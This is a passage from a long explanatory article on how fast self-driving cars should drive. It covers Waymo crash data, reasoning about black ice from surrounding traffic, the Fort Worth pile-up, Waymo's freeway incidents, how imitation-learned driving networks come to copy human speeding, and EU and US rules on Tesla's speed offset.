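| Stopped to pick up or drop off a passenger | 4 |
| Standing in a line of stopped cars | 1 |

At most 13 of the 48 crashes, or 27%, could have happened because the Waymo was driving slower than the traffic. The real number may be lower, since a moving Waymo may have been braking or turning. In one fatal case, a Waymo was leaving the road to park when a motorcycle struck it from behind. Solomon's method would have recorded this as the crash of a slow vehicle. Understanding AI also found a couple of possible cases of phantom braking, in which a car brakes for something that isn't there, and faster cruising would not prevent that.

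Counting only the collisions in which a slow car is hit misses crashes between other vehicles around it. The most dramatic crash in the review, in October 2025, left the Waymo undamaged. A routing error had sent the car, which wasn't approved for freeways, onto US 101 in San Francisco, where it stopped in the right lane about 30 m past an entrance ramp. Four vehicles got round it, but a fifth swerved into a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet (4.6 m) onto the road below.

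A better test would record how much slower than surrounding traffic each robotaxi was driving, and count hard braking and crashes among nearby vehicles. Waymo had completed 271.3 million driverless miles by June 2026, so it probably has enough data to try this on city streets.

### When only some cars keep to the limit

Campolettano and colleagues estimated that deaths on surface streets in Phoenix and San Francisco would fall by 30%, or about 82 a year, if every driver kept to the limit. They took human drivers' speeds from oncoming traffic, because a Waymo may slow the vehicles behind it. They then replaced that range of speeds with the range that Waymo's cars drove, and applied the exponential model to each part of it.

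The researchers work for Waymo, but a Swedish estimate they cite is broadly similar. It found that deaths in Sweden would fall by 20% if every speeding driver slowed to the limit. Both estimates are for roads where everyone obeys the limit, so neither shows what happens when some cars obey it and others speed.

There is less evidence about mixed traffic. Campolettano and colleagues also describe a Swedish study of speed limiters that switch on automatically within a mapped area. In its estimates, the 85th-percentile speed fell measurably once 10% of vehicles had a limiter, but came close to the limit only when more than 70% had one. The share needed was higher on slower roads. The fall includes the vehicles with limiters, so it doesn't show how much other drivers slowed down.

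The findings on dispersion and average speed allow a rough estimate of the trade-off on the example road. Suppose traffic averages 112 km/h and some cars switch to exactly 100 km/h without affecting the rest. The table uses the London figure for the effect of dispersion and an exponent of 3.9 for the effect of average speed on injury crashes.

| Standard deviation of speeds before the switch | Share of cars that switch to 100 km/h | Change in crashes from dispersion | Change in injury crashes from average speed |
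|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 10% | +0.4% | −4% |
| 10 km/h | 50% | −2% | −19% |
| 5 km/h | 10% | +6% | −4% |
| 5 km/h | 50% | +12% | −19% |

When speeds already differ widely, a few compliant cars hardly change how much they vary, and the lower average speed matters more. The first compliant cars could do slightly more harm than good if nearly everyone else drives at the same speed, but this changes as their share grows. The results for closely bunched traffic are especially uncertain because the London figure describes small changes. The calculation also ignores drivers who slow down behind a compliant car, which would lower the average further.

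### Motorways, rural roads and city streets

The claim that slowness causes crashes is most plausible on motorways, where speeds are high and there are no pedestrians whom a lower speed would protect. Even there, the size of the speed difference matters. Van den Berghe and colleagues cite research that puts the critical impact speed for severe injury in rear-end collisions at 55 km/h. A vehicle doing 112 km/h that ran into a car doing 100 km/h would hit it at a relative speed of only 12 km/h, although either driver might then lose control.

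A car joining a motorway at 50 km/h, or stopping just past the ramp as the Waymo did, creates a far larger speed difference. Slowing to 38 km/h for the bridge is also dangerous, because the difference of 74 km/h is well above the critical value. The self-driving car should slow down early, on dry road where the vehicles behind can still brake well, and turn on its hazard lights. Driving onto the ice at 112 km/h would avoid the speed difference only until the first vehicle had to brake.

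On a rural road with one lane each way, a car that obeys the limit can hold a whole queue to it. The Swedish researchers found the largest benefit from compliance on rural roads with limits of 70–90 km/h. But an impatient driver has to use the oncoming lane to get past. If that driver hits an oncoming car, the slow car may drive away undamaged, so the Adelaide rural study could have missed the slow car's part in such crashes. A self-driving car with a queue behind it could reduce this risk by pulling over where there is room.

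On a 30 km/h street, a self-driving car has little reason to match faster traffic. Estimates of the risk of death for a pedestrian who is hit vary widely. One cited by Van den Berghe and colleagues is 10% at 30 km/h and 80% at 50 km/h, while another is only 38% at 70 km/h. Both show the risk rising with speed. In a review of 40 European cities cited by Campolettano and colleagues, lowering limits to 30 km/h or 20 mph reduced deaths by 37% on average.

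The critical impact speed for severe injury is about 20 km/h for a pedestrian, compared with 55 km/h for people in a rear-end collision. A car that speeds up from 30 to 44 km/h to match the vehicle behind it avoids the risk of being rear-ended at a relative speed of 14 km/h, but is more likely to hit a pedestrian at a speed that could kill them.

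## When copying other drivers is unsafe

A self-driving car can copy other drivers by matching the speed of the vehicles around it. If its software learned to drive from recordings of people, it can also copy the drivers in those recordings. A car that ignores the speed of surrounding traffic may still speed because the drivers in its training data did.

### Traffic as evidence of ice

The speed of other vehicles is evidence about the road, since some of their drivers may have noticed a hazard that the car's sensors missed. Suppose a forecast puts the chance of ice on the bridge at 5%. Suppose also that traffic slows down there on 30% of icy mornings and on 2% of dry ones, perhaps because of a queue. If the car detects traffic slowing, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, gives the new chance of ice:

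P(ice | traffic slows) = (0.05 × 0.30)/(0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.02) ≈ 44%

If the traffic keeps its speed, the chance is:

P(ice | traffic does not slow) = (0.05 × 0.70)/(0.05 × 0.70 + 0.95 × 0.98) ≈ 3.6%

The probability of ice on the bridge is almost nine times the forecast value if traffic is slowing, but only about a quarter below it if traffic is steady. Most drivers don't notice black ice, so traffic usually stays steady whether the bridge is icy or dry.

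The planner that weighed travel time against the harm of a collision chose 58 km/h when the chance of ice was 5% and the car had 63 m of clear road. With the same settings, it would choose 38 km/h if it detected that traffic had slowed and about 65 km/h if it detected that traffic hadn't. Steady traffic at 112 km/h is therefore a reason to cross slightly faster, but still far below 112 km/h.

These percentages are invented, and the result depends heavily on how often traffic slows for other reasons. If it slows on 10% of dry mornings, as it might at rush hour, a slowdown raises the chance of ice only to about 14%. But this kind of false alarm does little harm, because the car has to slow down behind the other vehicles anyway.

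### Why ten cars may count as one

A long line of vehicles crossing the bridge at full speed is little better evidence that it is dry than a single vehicle, because the drivers are all looking at the same surface, and ice that one of them can't see is usually invisible to the rest. If ten drivers each judged the road independently, with the same percentages as before, and none slowed down, the chance of ice would fall to about 0.2%. But suppose that everyone can see the ice on 30% of icy mornings and nobody can on the other 70%. The chance of ice is then 3.6% whether one car, ten or a thousand cross without slowing down.

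Cars that copy one another add no independent evidence either. If each self-driving car in a line copies the speed of the one in front, and the first copied traffic that has since turned off, none of them has assessed the bridge, so the chance of ice is still 5%. A car at the back that treated ten cars' speeds as independent judgements would underestimate that chance by a factor of more than 25.

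A successful crossing doesn't show that the road has much grip, because cruising needs so little. The cars ahead may cross without slipping and still be unable to stop. A visible skid is much better evidence of how slippery the road is, because cars seldom skid on dry roads. A slip warning from a connected car is better still, because it comes from a measurement.

The other cars may also have winter tyres. Suppose these give the car in front a grip of 0.2 on the ice, while the self-driving car has 0.1. With 63 m of clear road, the car in front can stop from about 53 km/h, but the self-driving car can stop from only about 38 km/h. If the self-driving car also drove at 53 km/h, it would hit an obstacle at the end of that stretch at about 38 km/h.

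Drivers with winter tyres also have less reason to slow down. If traffic slowed on only 10% of icy mornings, seeing steady traffic would lower a self-driving car's estimate of the chance of ice only from 5% to 4.6%.

### The Fort Worth pile-up

On 11 February 2021, 130 vehicles crashed on an icy, elevated stretch of Interstate 35 West in Fort Worth, Texas, and six people died. According to the NTSB's *Multivehicle Crash in Icy Conditions on Interstate 35 West* (2023), the area had been below freezing for 36 hours. Three fixed signs in the last four miles before the crash site warned that bridges might ice in cold weather, and from 3:40 a.m. electronic signs warned of icy conditions.

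Many drivers kept going at ordinary motorway speeds. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *How did the I-35W 133-vehicle pileup on icy roadways in February 2021 happen?* gives the road operator's figures for 15 minutes before the collision. Vehicles averaged 65 mph (105 km/h) in the right lane and 82 mph (132 km/h) in the left, where the limit was 75 mph (121 km/h).

The first vehicle slid into a barrier at about 6:04 a.m., and nine minutes later a truck hit the disabled vehicles and blocked the lanes. Drivers kept arriving too fast to stop. Another truck crashed 20 minutes after the first slide. Its camera recorded a speed of no more than 66 mph (106 km/h) in the minute before the impact, and nobody overtook it. Stopped traffic came into view 15 seconds before the impact.

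A car driver coming over the crest before the crash site could see about 290 m ahead, on a 3% downhill slope. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, stopping from 105 km/h on that slope takes about 300 m at a grip of 0.2 and 660 m at 0.1. At the lower grip, a car matching the right lane's speed of 105 km/h would have hit the stopped vehicles at about 81 km/h. The posted limit allowed an even higher travel speed.

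At a grip of 0.1, the car would have had to slow to about 68 km/h to stop within the distance it could see. That is 37 km/h below the right-lane average, which is itself a risk, but probably a smaller one than reaching a blocked road at 105 km/h.

The NTSB concluded that ice was the probable cause of the crash, and that it was made worse because the road's operator failed to monitor it and drivers went too fast for the conditions. The investigation doesn't establish whether drivers copied one another or each made the same mistake. Either way, a car that judged the road by the traffic would have misjudged it too. A maintenance crew looking for ice had driven through the area at about 5:15 a.m. and detected no moisture.

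Given the forecast and the signs, a car might reasonably have estimated a 50% chance of ice that morning. With the percentages used earlier, seeing that traffic did not slow would lower this estimate only to 42%.

Drivers who notice a hazard may still slow down too little. The NTSB cites a study of a foggy stretch of highway in Virginia, where drivers slowed somewhat in poor visibility but their average speed was still too high for the distance they could see. When traffic slows, a self-driving car should therefore recalculate its own speed, which may be lower than the speed of the traffic.

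### The Waymo that tried to pass a police slowdown

On 6 November 2026, a driverless Waymo made the opposite mistake on Interstate 280 near San Francisco when it tried to pass a highway patrol traffic break. In a traffic break, patrol cars slow or hold all the traffic behind them while crews deal with a hazard ahead. According to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*, several officers used their cars to block the Waymo, and it then stayed back with the other traffic.

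Accounts differ on how a Waymo robotaxi tried to pass police cars. Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, describes the car edging towards an opening and hesitating, whereas Jalopnik's *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* says it tried to speed past in the left lane. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that it briefly drove onto the shoulder. Police1 reports that the highway patrol was clearing debris, though Jalopnik mentions a construction vehicle and workers standing in the road.

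Waymo had not commented on the incident when Police1 reported it, so the cause is unclear. The software may have treated the patrol cars as slow vehicles to overtake. Obeying the posted limit would not have prevented the incident, because a car can pass a police slowdown without exceeding the limit. Copying the other drivers would have prevented it, since they all stayed behind the patrol cars. When every lane of an open freeway slows at once behind the police, there is almost certainly a reason, even if the car's sensors can't detect it.

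Three days later, three Waymos drove into a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the DMV cited both incidents but said it acted because Waymos kept entering active construction zones, so the attempt to pass the police seems to have been a supporting reason at most.

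Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all its markets, the second time in 2026 that it had halted them in California over safety problems. It is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. To have the restriction lifted, it must give the DMV evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations.

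On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls that appear to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles, according to Rivers. One concerns 11 incidents between 1 October and 9 November in which Waymos entered closed freeway lanes. None involved a collision. Waymo had no permanent fix, so it kept its cars off freeways.

The other recall concerns officers directing traffic at intersections. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that this recall followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo finished the update for this recall on 6 November, the day of the freeway incident. An update for intersections would not necessarily make a car stay behind a moving police slowdown.

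### How a network learns to speed

Imitation learning starts with recordings of people driving. For each moment, the developers store the camera images and what the driver did next. A neural network takes the images and predicts that action, for example the car's speed a second later. The training software compares the prediction with what the driver really did, adjusts the network slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over a very large number of examples. A common measure of the error is the average of:

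(v_predicted − v_human)²

The formula used to train the network includes neither the posted limit nor the road's grip. The network minimises it by predicting the average speed of the recorded drivers in situations it can't tell apart. Where those drivers average 112 km/h, the training software therefore counts a prediction of 100 as an error, even if 100 is the limit, so the car can learn to speed without any engineer deciding that it should.

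The bridge presents the same problem. Suppose recorded drivers who slow for the bridge do 60 km/h and the rest do 112 km/h. With the percentages used earlier, drivers slow on 3.4% of mornings. If the network can't distinguish black ice from bare road in the images, it learns the average speed, which is about 110 km/h. Some networks instead output the most likely human action, which here is 112 km/h.

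A low training error doesn't guarantee good driving either. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), a driving-simulator study, explains that training covers only situations the human drivers encountered. On the road, the network's errors can take the car into situations that nobody recorded, where it makes larger errors, and these can compound. For example, careful drivers seldom reach ice too fast and start to slide, so the recordings are likely to contain few if any examples of it.

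### Copying the wrong cue

A network can also learn to react to something that merely accompanies the driver's reason for acting. Researchers call this causal confusion. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of two networks that learn when to brake from the same recordings. The images for one include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes, while the images for the other have the dashboard masked.

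Both networks predict the recorded braking well, but the first has learned to brake when the brake light is on. On the road, the light comes on only after the car has begun to brake, so the car fails to brake for a pedestrian. The second network has less information but drives better, because it has to react to the pedestrian.

Giving a network the car's recent movements can have a similar effect. De Haan and colleagues reproduce another team's results from a realistic video game, comparing a network that received the car's past path with one that did not.

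| Measure | With past path | Without past path |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting recorded driving (perplexity, lower is better) | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The network with more information predicted human driving better but drove worse on all three measures. The collision counts are weak evidence on their own because they varied so much.

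For a network trained to copy drivers, the easiest cue for choosing a speed is the car's current speed. If recorded drivers hold their speed in 99 moments out of 100, a network that always predicts no change will be right 99% of the time but will never brake. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (Tang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) calls this driving by inertia and attributes it to designs that mix the car's own motion into the network's picture of the scene early on. The paper's alternative uses one branch to plan from the scene without that information and another that relies on the car's motion. A third part combines the two plans.

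Tang and colleagues report that this greatly reduces the network's reliance on its own motion. Their main tests compare its plans with recorded drives, so its mistakes can't affect what happens next, though they also ran some tests in an interactive simulator. The network perceives an area of 60 by 30 m and plans three seconds ahead. That range is too short to slow gently from 100 km/h to 38 km/h before an icy bridge, even if the network uses the scene perfectly.

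Another remedy is to hide the car's past motion at random during training, so that the network can't depend on it. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) lists this among earlier approaches. In their experiments, De Haan and colleagues got better results than this by training one network to drive with many combinations of cues hidden, then using a limited number of trials to find which combination worked best.

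In some of these trials, a human expert says what the right action is, but an expert may not recognise black ice in an image either. In others, the network drives and the researchers measure how well it does. For ice, this would require a closed test track or a simulator with realistic tyres.

The problem was still unsolved in November 2026. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) notes that networks can achieve competitive driving scores using only the car's own motion and its route, without images of the road. It also questions whether a model's written explanations of its driving reflect what determines its actions. A model might output "slowing because the bridge may be icy" but not slow down for an icy bridge when the car in front keeps going.

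If most slowdowns in the training recordings follow a slowdown by the vehicle ahead, a network may learn to slow down only when that vehicle does. The car will then copy traffic even though nobody explicitly programmed it to. If it is the first to reach an icy bridge that morning, it will have no vehicle to copy and may not slow down.

### Why more recordings are not enough

Suppose a company collects a million recordings of bridge crossings, and one in 1,000 is on black ice. If drivers slow on 30% of the icy crossings and 2% of the dry ones, the company has 300 examples of slowing on ice and almost 20,000 of slowing on dry road. In the other 700 icy crossings, drivers kept to full speed, so a car trained to copy them would learn the wrong response from most of the examples on ice.

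Repeating the icy recordings a hundred times in training doesn't help, because 70% of them still show drivers who didn't slow down. Drivers who crossed too fast without crashing look like good examples. If the company removes recordings of crashes because they show bad driving, it also removes the evidence that the drivers who didn't crash were going too fast.

*Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* treats the range of situations in the demonstrations as the basic limit on what a network can learn by copying. The researchers began with a very small set of demonstrations and later generated routes systematically to cover more situations. To cover ice, a company could hire drivers, tell them that a test bridge is icy, and record them crossing it at a safe speed. The network would still need an input that distinguishes ice from water. With an air thermometer, it could at least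 learn to slow down for any wet-looking bridge on a freezing morning.

### Choosing which drivers to copy

The simplest way to stop a network learning to speed is to discard every recording in which the driver exceeds the limit. On the example road, this would leave only about 12% of the recordings. The drivers in those recordings average about 95 km/h, and many may be stuck behind a truck, so the network could learn to drive below the limit and follow other vehicles too closely.

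The company could keep the fast recordings, lower the speeds in them to the posted limit and leave the steering unchanged. This preserves far more data than discarding them, but it requires the correct limit for every stretch of road, and it doesn't correct the speed of a driver who crosses ice at 100 km/h.

Tesla could train its European software on recordings of people driving its cars manually in Europe. These would cover local signs and priority rules. Using only manual driving would also prevent a feedback loop in which the software speeds and the next version learns from recordings of it. However, European drivers speed too, so the car would learn to speed as they do unless Tesla also selected or corrected the recordings for speed.

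### Penalties for driving too fast

The usual error formula treats driving too fast and too slowly as equally bad. *DriveDPO* (2025) points out that in emergency braking, a plan that runs ahead of the human driver's path may cause a collision, while one that lags behind it tends to be safe. If the recorded driver crosses the ice at 50 km/h, predictions of 40 and 60 km/h count as equal errors. But with a grip of 0.1 and an obstacle 63 m ahead, a car braking from 40 km/h would hit it at about 12 km/h, and a car braking from 60 km/h would hit it at about 47 km/h.

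Developers can penalise excess speed more heavily, but this doesn't give the network any new information about the ice. The recorded drivers did 60 km/h on 3.4% of mornings and 112 km/h on the rest. If the penalty is proportional to the difference in speed, the penalty for being too fast would have to be more than 28 times the penalty for being too slow before the network's output changed to 60. The car would then cross at 60 every morning, dry or icy.

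In reinforcement learning, the network learns from results instead. It tries different actions, usually in a simulator, and the training software rewards progress and penalises speeding or crashing. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* describes RAD, a system that uses specialised rewards to teach a network the real causes of good and bad outcomes.

The network will learn to speed if the penalty for speeding is smaller than the reward for saving time. For example, driving 10 km at 112 km/h instead of 100 km/h saves about 39 seconds. If each second saved earns one point, a 30-point penalty for speeding over that distance is too small. A larger penalty would discourage speeding but still leave the trade-off inside the network, where a regulator can't easily check it.

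*TerraTransfer* (2026) trains a driving system without human demonstrations. The system learns through self-play, in which simulated cars that it controls practise driving among one another, and this skill is then transferred to a network that uses camera images. In realistic simulated scenes, its overall score was slightly higher than that of any other published system, including those trained by imitation. This is good evidence that a network can drive well without copying human drivers or their speeding.

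But the cars in that training are simple boxes, so the network gets no information from brake lights or hand signals, which help a driver recognise a hazard ahead or obey a police officer. The researchers plan to correct this with real-world data, which could reintroduce human habits. The simulator also models how vehicles move but not the forces on them, so it can't simulate ice or teach a car that it may be unable to stop there.

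### Putting a cap on a learned planner

A more direct remedy is to let the network plan and then stop it from exceeding a speed that engineers have set separately:

v = min(v_network, v_limit, v_sight)

As before, v_sight accounts for both sight distance and estimated grip. An inspector can test this cap without knowing how the network works. The network can learn steering and courtesy from drivers who speed, but the cap keeps it from copying their speed.

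However, applying the cap after the network has made its plan can create problems. Suppose the network plans to change lanes at 112 km/h into a gap between two vehicles, and the cap cuts the car's speed to 100 km/h. After five seconds, the car will be about 17 m behind its planned position, where the vehicle at the back of the gap may be. The planner should therefore recheck the lane change at the lower speed, or choose among plans that already respect the cap.

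*Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes CLAP-AD, a system that learns the path by imitation but not the speed. It scores several candidate speeds with a function learned from physical safety constraints. Engineers or users can change which speeds it prefers without retraining it. On a simulated test of how well a car keeps to a requested speed, CLAP-AD scored 82.5, almost 13 points more than the best earlier system.

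That result is promising for controlling a learned planner, but it doesn't help if the requested speed is wrong, as when the Tesla in Brussels used the wrong limits. A cap that assumed dry asphalt on an icy bridge would also be wrong. Where the car can't identify the surface, the cap has to account for the forecast chance of ice.

### Tesla's plan to learn what drivers want

Tesla is working on a form of copying in which the car learns from a single driver. EVANNEX's *Tesla Just Confirmed Max Speed Control Is Not Coming Back to FSD*, a post on a vendor's blog, quotes Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, calling a manual maximum speed "an anti pattern", meaning a design that looks useful but works badly. Tesla instead wants to learn drivers' "implied preferences". According to EVANNEX, the system would record when a driver presses the accelerator because the car is too slow, or eases off because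 it is too fast, and adjust itself over many trips. The feature had no release date.

Learning the driver's preferences could make the car more pleasant to use, and some preferences, such as taking bends more gently, raise no safety problem. But a driver who presses the accelerator may like going fast, be overtaking a truck, or be correcting for a speed limit the car misread. If the software treats every press as a general preference for speed, a correction on a motorway could make the car drive faster on a residential street.

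A driver who doesn't intervene may also not be happy with the speed. Suppose a driver prefers 112 km/h, presses the accelerator when the car drops below 107, but doesn't brake until it reaches 127. Software that treats inaction as approval could settle at 125 km/h. A driver who isn't paying attention would let the speed vary even more before intervening.

The preferences will also come mostly from dry roads. After 200 dry mornings on which the driver pressed the accelerator before the bridge, the software would have a confident estimate of how fast that driver likes to cross it, but the estimate would contain almost no information about a safe speed on the first icy morning.

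EVANNEX suggests that dropping the manual setting would help Tesla with European regulators. The change would remove a control that encourages drivers to choose a margin above the limit, but the Swedish letter objected to systematic speeding, which a learned preference could still cause. A learned preference would also be harder to inspect, because two cars with the same software could drive at different speeds on the same road, and neither driver would have a number on the screen to check.

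A safer design would use the learned preference only to set a speed below the caps for the posted limit, sight distance and grip. It could also treat braking differently from acceleration. If many drivers brake before the same shaded bridge on freezing mornings, that is a good reason to slow every car there, including those whose drivers usually press the accelerator.

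## What the law allows and who answers for speeding

A driver who uses a driver assistance system is legally responsible for speeding, even when the software chose the speed. In August 2026, police in Parker, Colorado, stopped a Tesla doing 64 mph (103 km/h) in a 45 mph (72 km/h) zone, and the driver blamed Full Self-Driving. SlashGear's *Man Gets Busted For Speeding* reports that the police rejected the excuse for that reason.

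A robotaxi has no driver to fine, and legislators have dealt with this in different ways. Texas treats the owner of the automated driving system, usually a company, as the car's operator for traffic offences. California lets the police report the manufacturer to the state, and Britain makes a company answer for how the car drives.

Those rules apply after a car has sped, while separate laws determine whether a manufacturer may sell a car that can speed by itself. According to RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, American manufacturers certify their own cars and the regulator checks them later, whereas in the EU an authority must approve them first. European governments therefore had to take a position on Tesla's speed functions before most Europeans could use them.

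### What UN Regulation 171 permits

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) sets the approval rules for driver assistance systems in Europe. The system must try to determine the speed limit, display it continuously, and keep the car at or below a "current maximum speed", which comes either from the detected limit or from a speed the driver sets. The driver can set a speed above the detected limit, but the car must then show a visual warning when it exceeds that limit.

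Paragraph 5.3.7.4.9 more narrowly forbids the system from letting the driver set "a default offset" that puts the maximum above the detected limit. This ban makes a difference when the limit changes. While the limit stays at 100 km/h, the driver can reach 110 km/h with or without a default offset.

| How the car gets above a detected limit of 100 km/h | Status under the 2024 text | What happens when the limit drops to 80 km/h |
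|---|---|---|
| Driver presses the accelerator | Allowed | On release, the system returns to its own maximum, now 80 |
| Driver sets a maximum of 110 | Allowed, with a warning | The maximum falls to 80 |
| Driver sets a 10% offset | Forbidden if it is a default offset | The maximum falls to 88 |
| Software raises the maximum to suit traffic | Not among the permitted sources of a maximum | Depends on the traffic |

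With the first two methods, a driver who wants to speed has to decide to do so again each time the limit falls, whereas an offset carries over to the new limit.

Tesla could point to another paragraph, under which the system "shall aim to" avoid disrupting the flow of traffic by adapting to the vehicles around it. But the regulation uses "shall aim to" for things that may not always be possible or appropriate. The ban on default offsets uses "shall", which means the system must always comply. The regulation also allows technically reasonable tolerances, for example for an inaccurate speedometer, but a percentage that a driver selects to keep up with other cars is hard to describe as a measurement error.

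The paragraphs on speed limits don't mention ice, but manufacturers must declare the conditions their system is designed for, and the system must try to detect when it is outside them and alert the driver. If the system can't detect one of those boundaries, the manufacturer has to convince the approval authority that this doesn't make it unsafe. A manufacturer would probably have to do this for black ice, and the natural justification, that a human is watching the road, is weak where the human can't see the ice either.

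### The Article 39 exemption

Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law, Regulation 2018/858, lets a country approve new technology that conflicts with existing rules. The applicant must show that the technology is at least as safe as those rules require. The approval is provisional and applies only in that country unless others recognise it. The Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles, made up of representatives of EU countries, then votes on whether to extend it to the whole EU.

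RDW approved Tesla's system this way on 10 April 2026. Tesla requested five exemptions in its dossier. Four concern hands-free driving, manoeuvres that the system starts by itself, and cornering forces. The fifth would let the software raise the maximum speed to suit surrounding traffic "even when this exceeds the detected speed limit". This feature, Contextual Max Speed, needed an exemption because under the regulation the maximum can come only from the detected limit or the driver's setting.

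Speed Offset is not among the five requests. According to Auto.cz, ETSC therefore argues that the exemption never covered it and that the ban still applies. ETSC appears to be right, judging by the published documents. RDW may have had a legal basis that it hasn't published, since it keeps some of the information manufacturers give it confidential.

RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 3,000 hours of testing by RDW on tracks and public roads, and data from 1.8 million km of European driving. RDW also made Tesla report on the system every month instead of every year. By June, nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million km in the Netherlands with the system "without any relevant incidents".

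RDW's statement doesn't define a relevant incident, and a car that did 45 km/h past a school without hitting anyone would presumably not count as one. The 24 million km driven is also a short distance for judging the worst outcomes. Roughly one person dies for every 200 million km driven on Dutch roads, so ordinary driving over the same distance would most likely have caused no deaths either.

### From 50% to 10%

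The offset was the main obstacle to wider approval. Tesla Mag reported that two member states raised concerns about it at a committee meeting on 5 May. On 6 October the German transport minister, Steffen Bilger, announced a deal in which Tesla would cut the largest offset from 50% to 10%. He also promised to support quick approval across Europe. RDW approved the change on 3 November. The offset now also resets to zero each time the driver starts the car. Other speed functions, which RDW did not name, are now off by default.

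A second update followed on 16 November. UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring* reports that drivers must now confirm a maximum above the displayed value by scrolling a control on the steering wheel, and that the speed sign on the screen pulses red while the car is over the limit.

On the example road, the smaller offset still lets a driver almost match the traffic. The cut matters far more in town, where it lowers the top speed allowed in a 30 km/h zone from 45 to 33 km/h. But if the car misreads the 30 km/h limit as 50, as the one in Brussels often did, a 10% offset still permits 55 km/h.

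ETSC says the smaller offset is just as unlawful. According to SicurAUTO.it's *TAD Tesla (ex FSD)* (2026), ETSC argues that resetting the offset at each start changes nothing, because the driver can still set it for a whole journey. Whether ETSC is right depends largely on what "default" means. If it means a setting that persists from one journey to the next, the new version may comply, though the old one did not. If it means a margin that the car adds automatically to each new limit, both versions break the rule. The second reading better fits the rest of the regulation, which cancels a driver's higher maximum whenever the limit drops below it.

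ETSC also calculates that a 10% offset allows 132 km/h on a motorway with a limit of 120. But another paragraph bars the system from assisting above the country's highest limit, so assistance above 120 km/h on that motorway should be possible only if another road in the country has a higher limit. This rule would also explain the 120 km/h cap in Finland.

The EU is stricter about a related technology. Since July 2024 it has required every new car to have intelligent speed assistance, which warns drivers who exceed the limit or gently slows the car, though they can override it. The technical rules on EUR-Lex give numerical speed signs priority over any other information in the vehicle. A system that followed the same principle would not have switched to 50 after reading a 30 sign in Brussels.

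### The vote in December

The committee may vote on 15 December. Its draft agenda lists the Dutch request "with possible vote" for the first time, according to TechCentral.ie. Approval requires the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states that together have at least 65% of the EU's population.

The Netherlands made the request, and Germany has backed it since the October deal. France, one of the most vocal critics, at first said it would oppose the system as it then stood, but on 4 December its transport minister, Philippe Tabarot, said France would vote in favour. Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) adds that the French ministry has asked Tesla to monitor the system more closely in France and respond promptly to drivers' feedback.

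Sweden is the clearest opponent. Its Transport Administration wrote the critical letter in April, and in June a spokesperson for the administration told Reuters that the Swedish representative would vote yes only if Tesla removed the ability to speed, according to Claims Journal (2026). But the Transport Agency, which represents Sweden on the committee, said it was still forming a position. Tesla has since reduced the offset without removing it, so it has not met the administration's condition.

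Twelve countries, including the Netherlands, now allow the system. Italy, the most recent, recognised the Dutch approval on 19 November but still requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. If all twelve vote yes with Germany and France, that makes 14 states with about 62% of the EU's population. Any one of Spain, Poland or Romania could then supply both the fifteenth vote and the missing population. Sweden could supply the vote, but with fewer than 11 million people it would leave the population total slightly short. As Finland has pointed out, though, a country that recognised the approval doesn't have to vote for it.

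If the committee rejects the request, RDW must withdraw its approval within six months, and the national approvals based on it will lapse. But ETSC knows of no Article 39 request that the committee has rejected.

A yes vote would oblige the Commission, under Article 40, to start adapting the general rules to the new technology, which Traficom expects to take about two years. Every manufacturer, not only Tesla, could then use it. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* objects that this turns a vote on one product, taken behind closed doors, into a major policy decision. The objection is strongest for Contextual Max Speed, which Tesla explicitly asked for. It is less clear that the Commission would have to write Speed Offset into the rules, since Tesla never listed it as an exemption.

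### Speeding and slow driving in the United States

American states set their own traffic laws and may make a speed limit either prima facie or absolute. A driver who exceeds a prima facie limit can defend against the charge by proving that the speed was safe, a defence that absolute limits rule out. California's general maximums for highways and two-lane undivided roads are absolute, so a driver cannot justify exceeding them by pointing to the speed of surrounding traffic. The state's prima facie limits apply mainly on slower streets, such as those in residential districts, where matching fast traffic is hardest to justify.

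Most states also forbid drivers to impede traffic. Section 22400 of the California Vehicle Code bans driving so slowly that the car blocks "the normal and reasonable movement of traffic", unless safe operation, a steep grade or the law makes the lower speed necessary. The last exception covers a car driving at the speed limit, so the rule doesn't oblige anyone to speed.

A self-driving car that keeps to the speed limit may still have to change lanes. Section 21654 requires vehicles going slower than the normal speed of traffic to keep to the right, with exceptions such as overtaking. On a two-lane road where passing is unsafe, section 21656 requires a slow vehicle with five or more others lined up behind it to pull off at the next suitable place. A self-driving car can follow both rules without speeding, and its designers should program them in along with the speed limit.

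If a car slows sharply for suspected ice on a bridge that turns out to be dry, a court would probably ask what a careful driver could have known while approaching it. A log showing an air temperature of 1 °C, a shaded bridge and a forecast of ice would be good evidence that slowing was reasonable.

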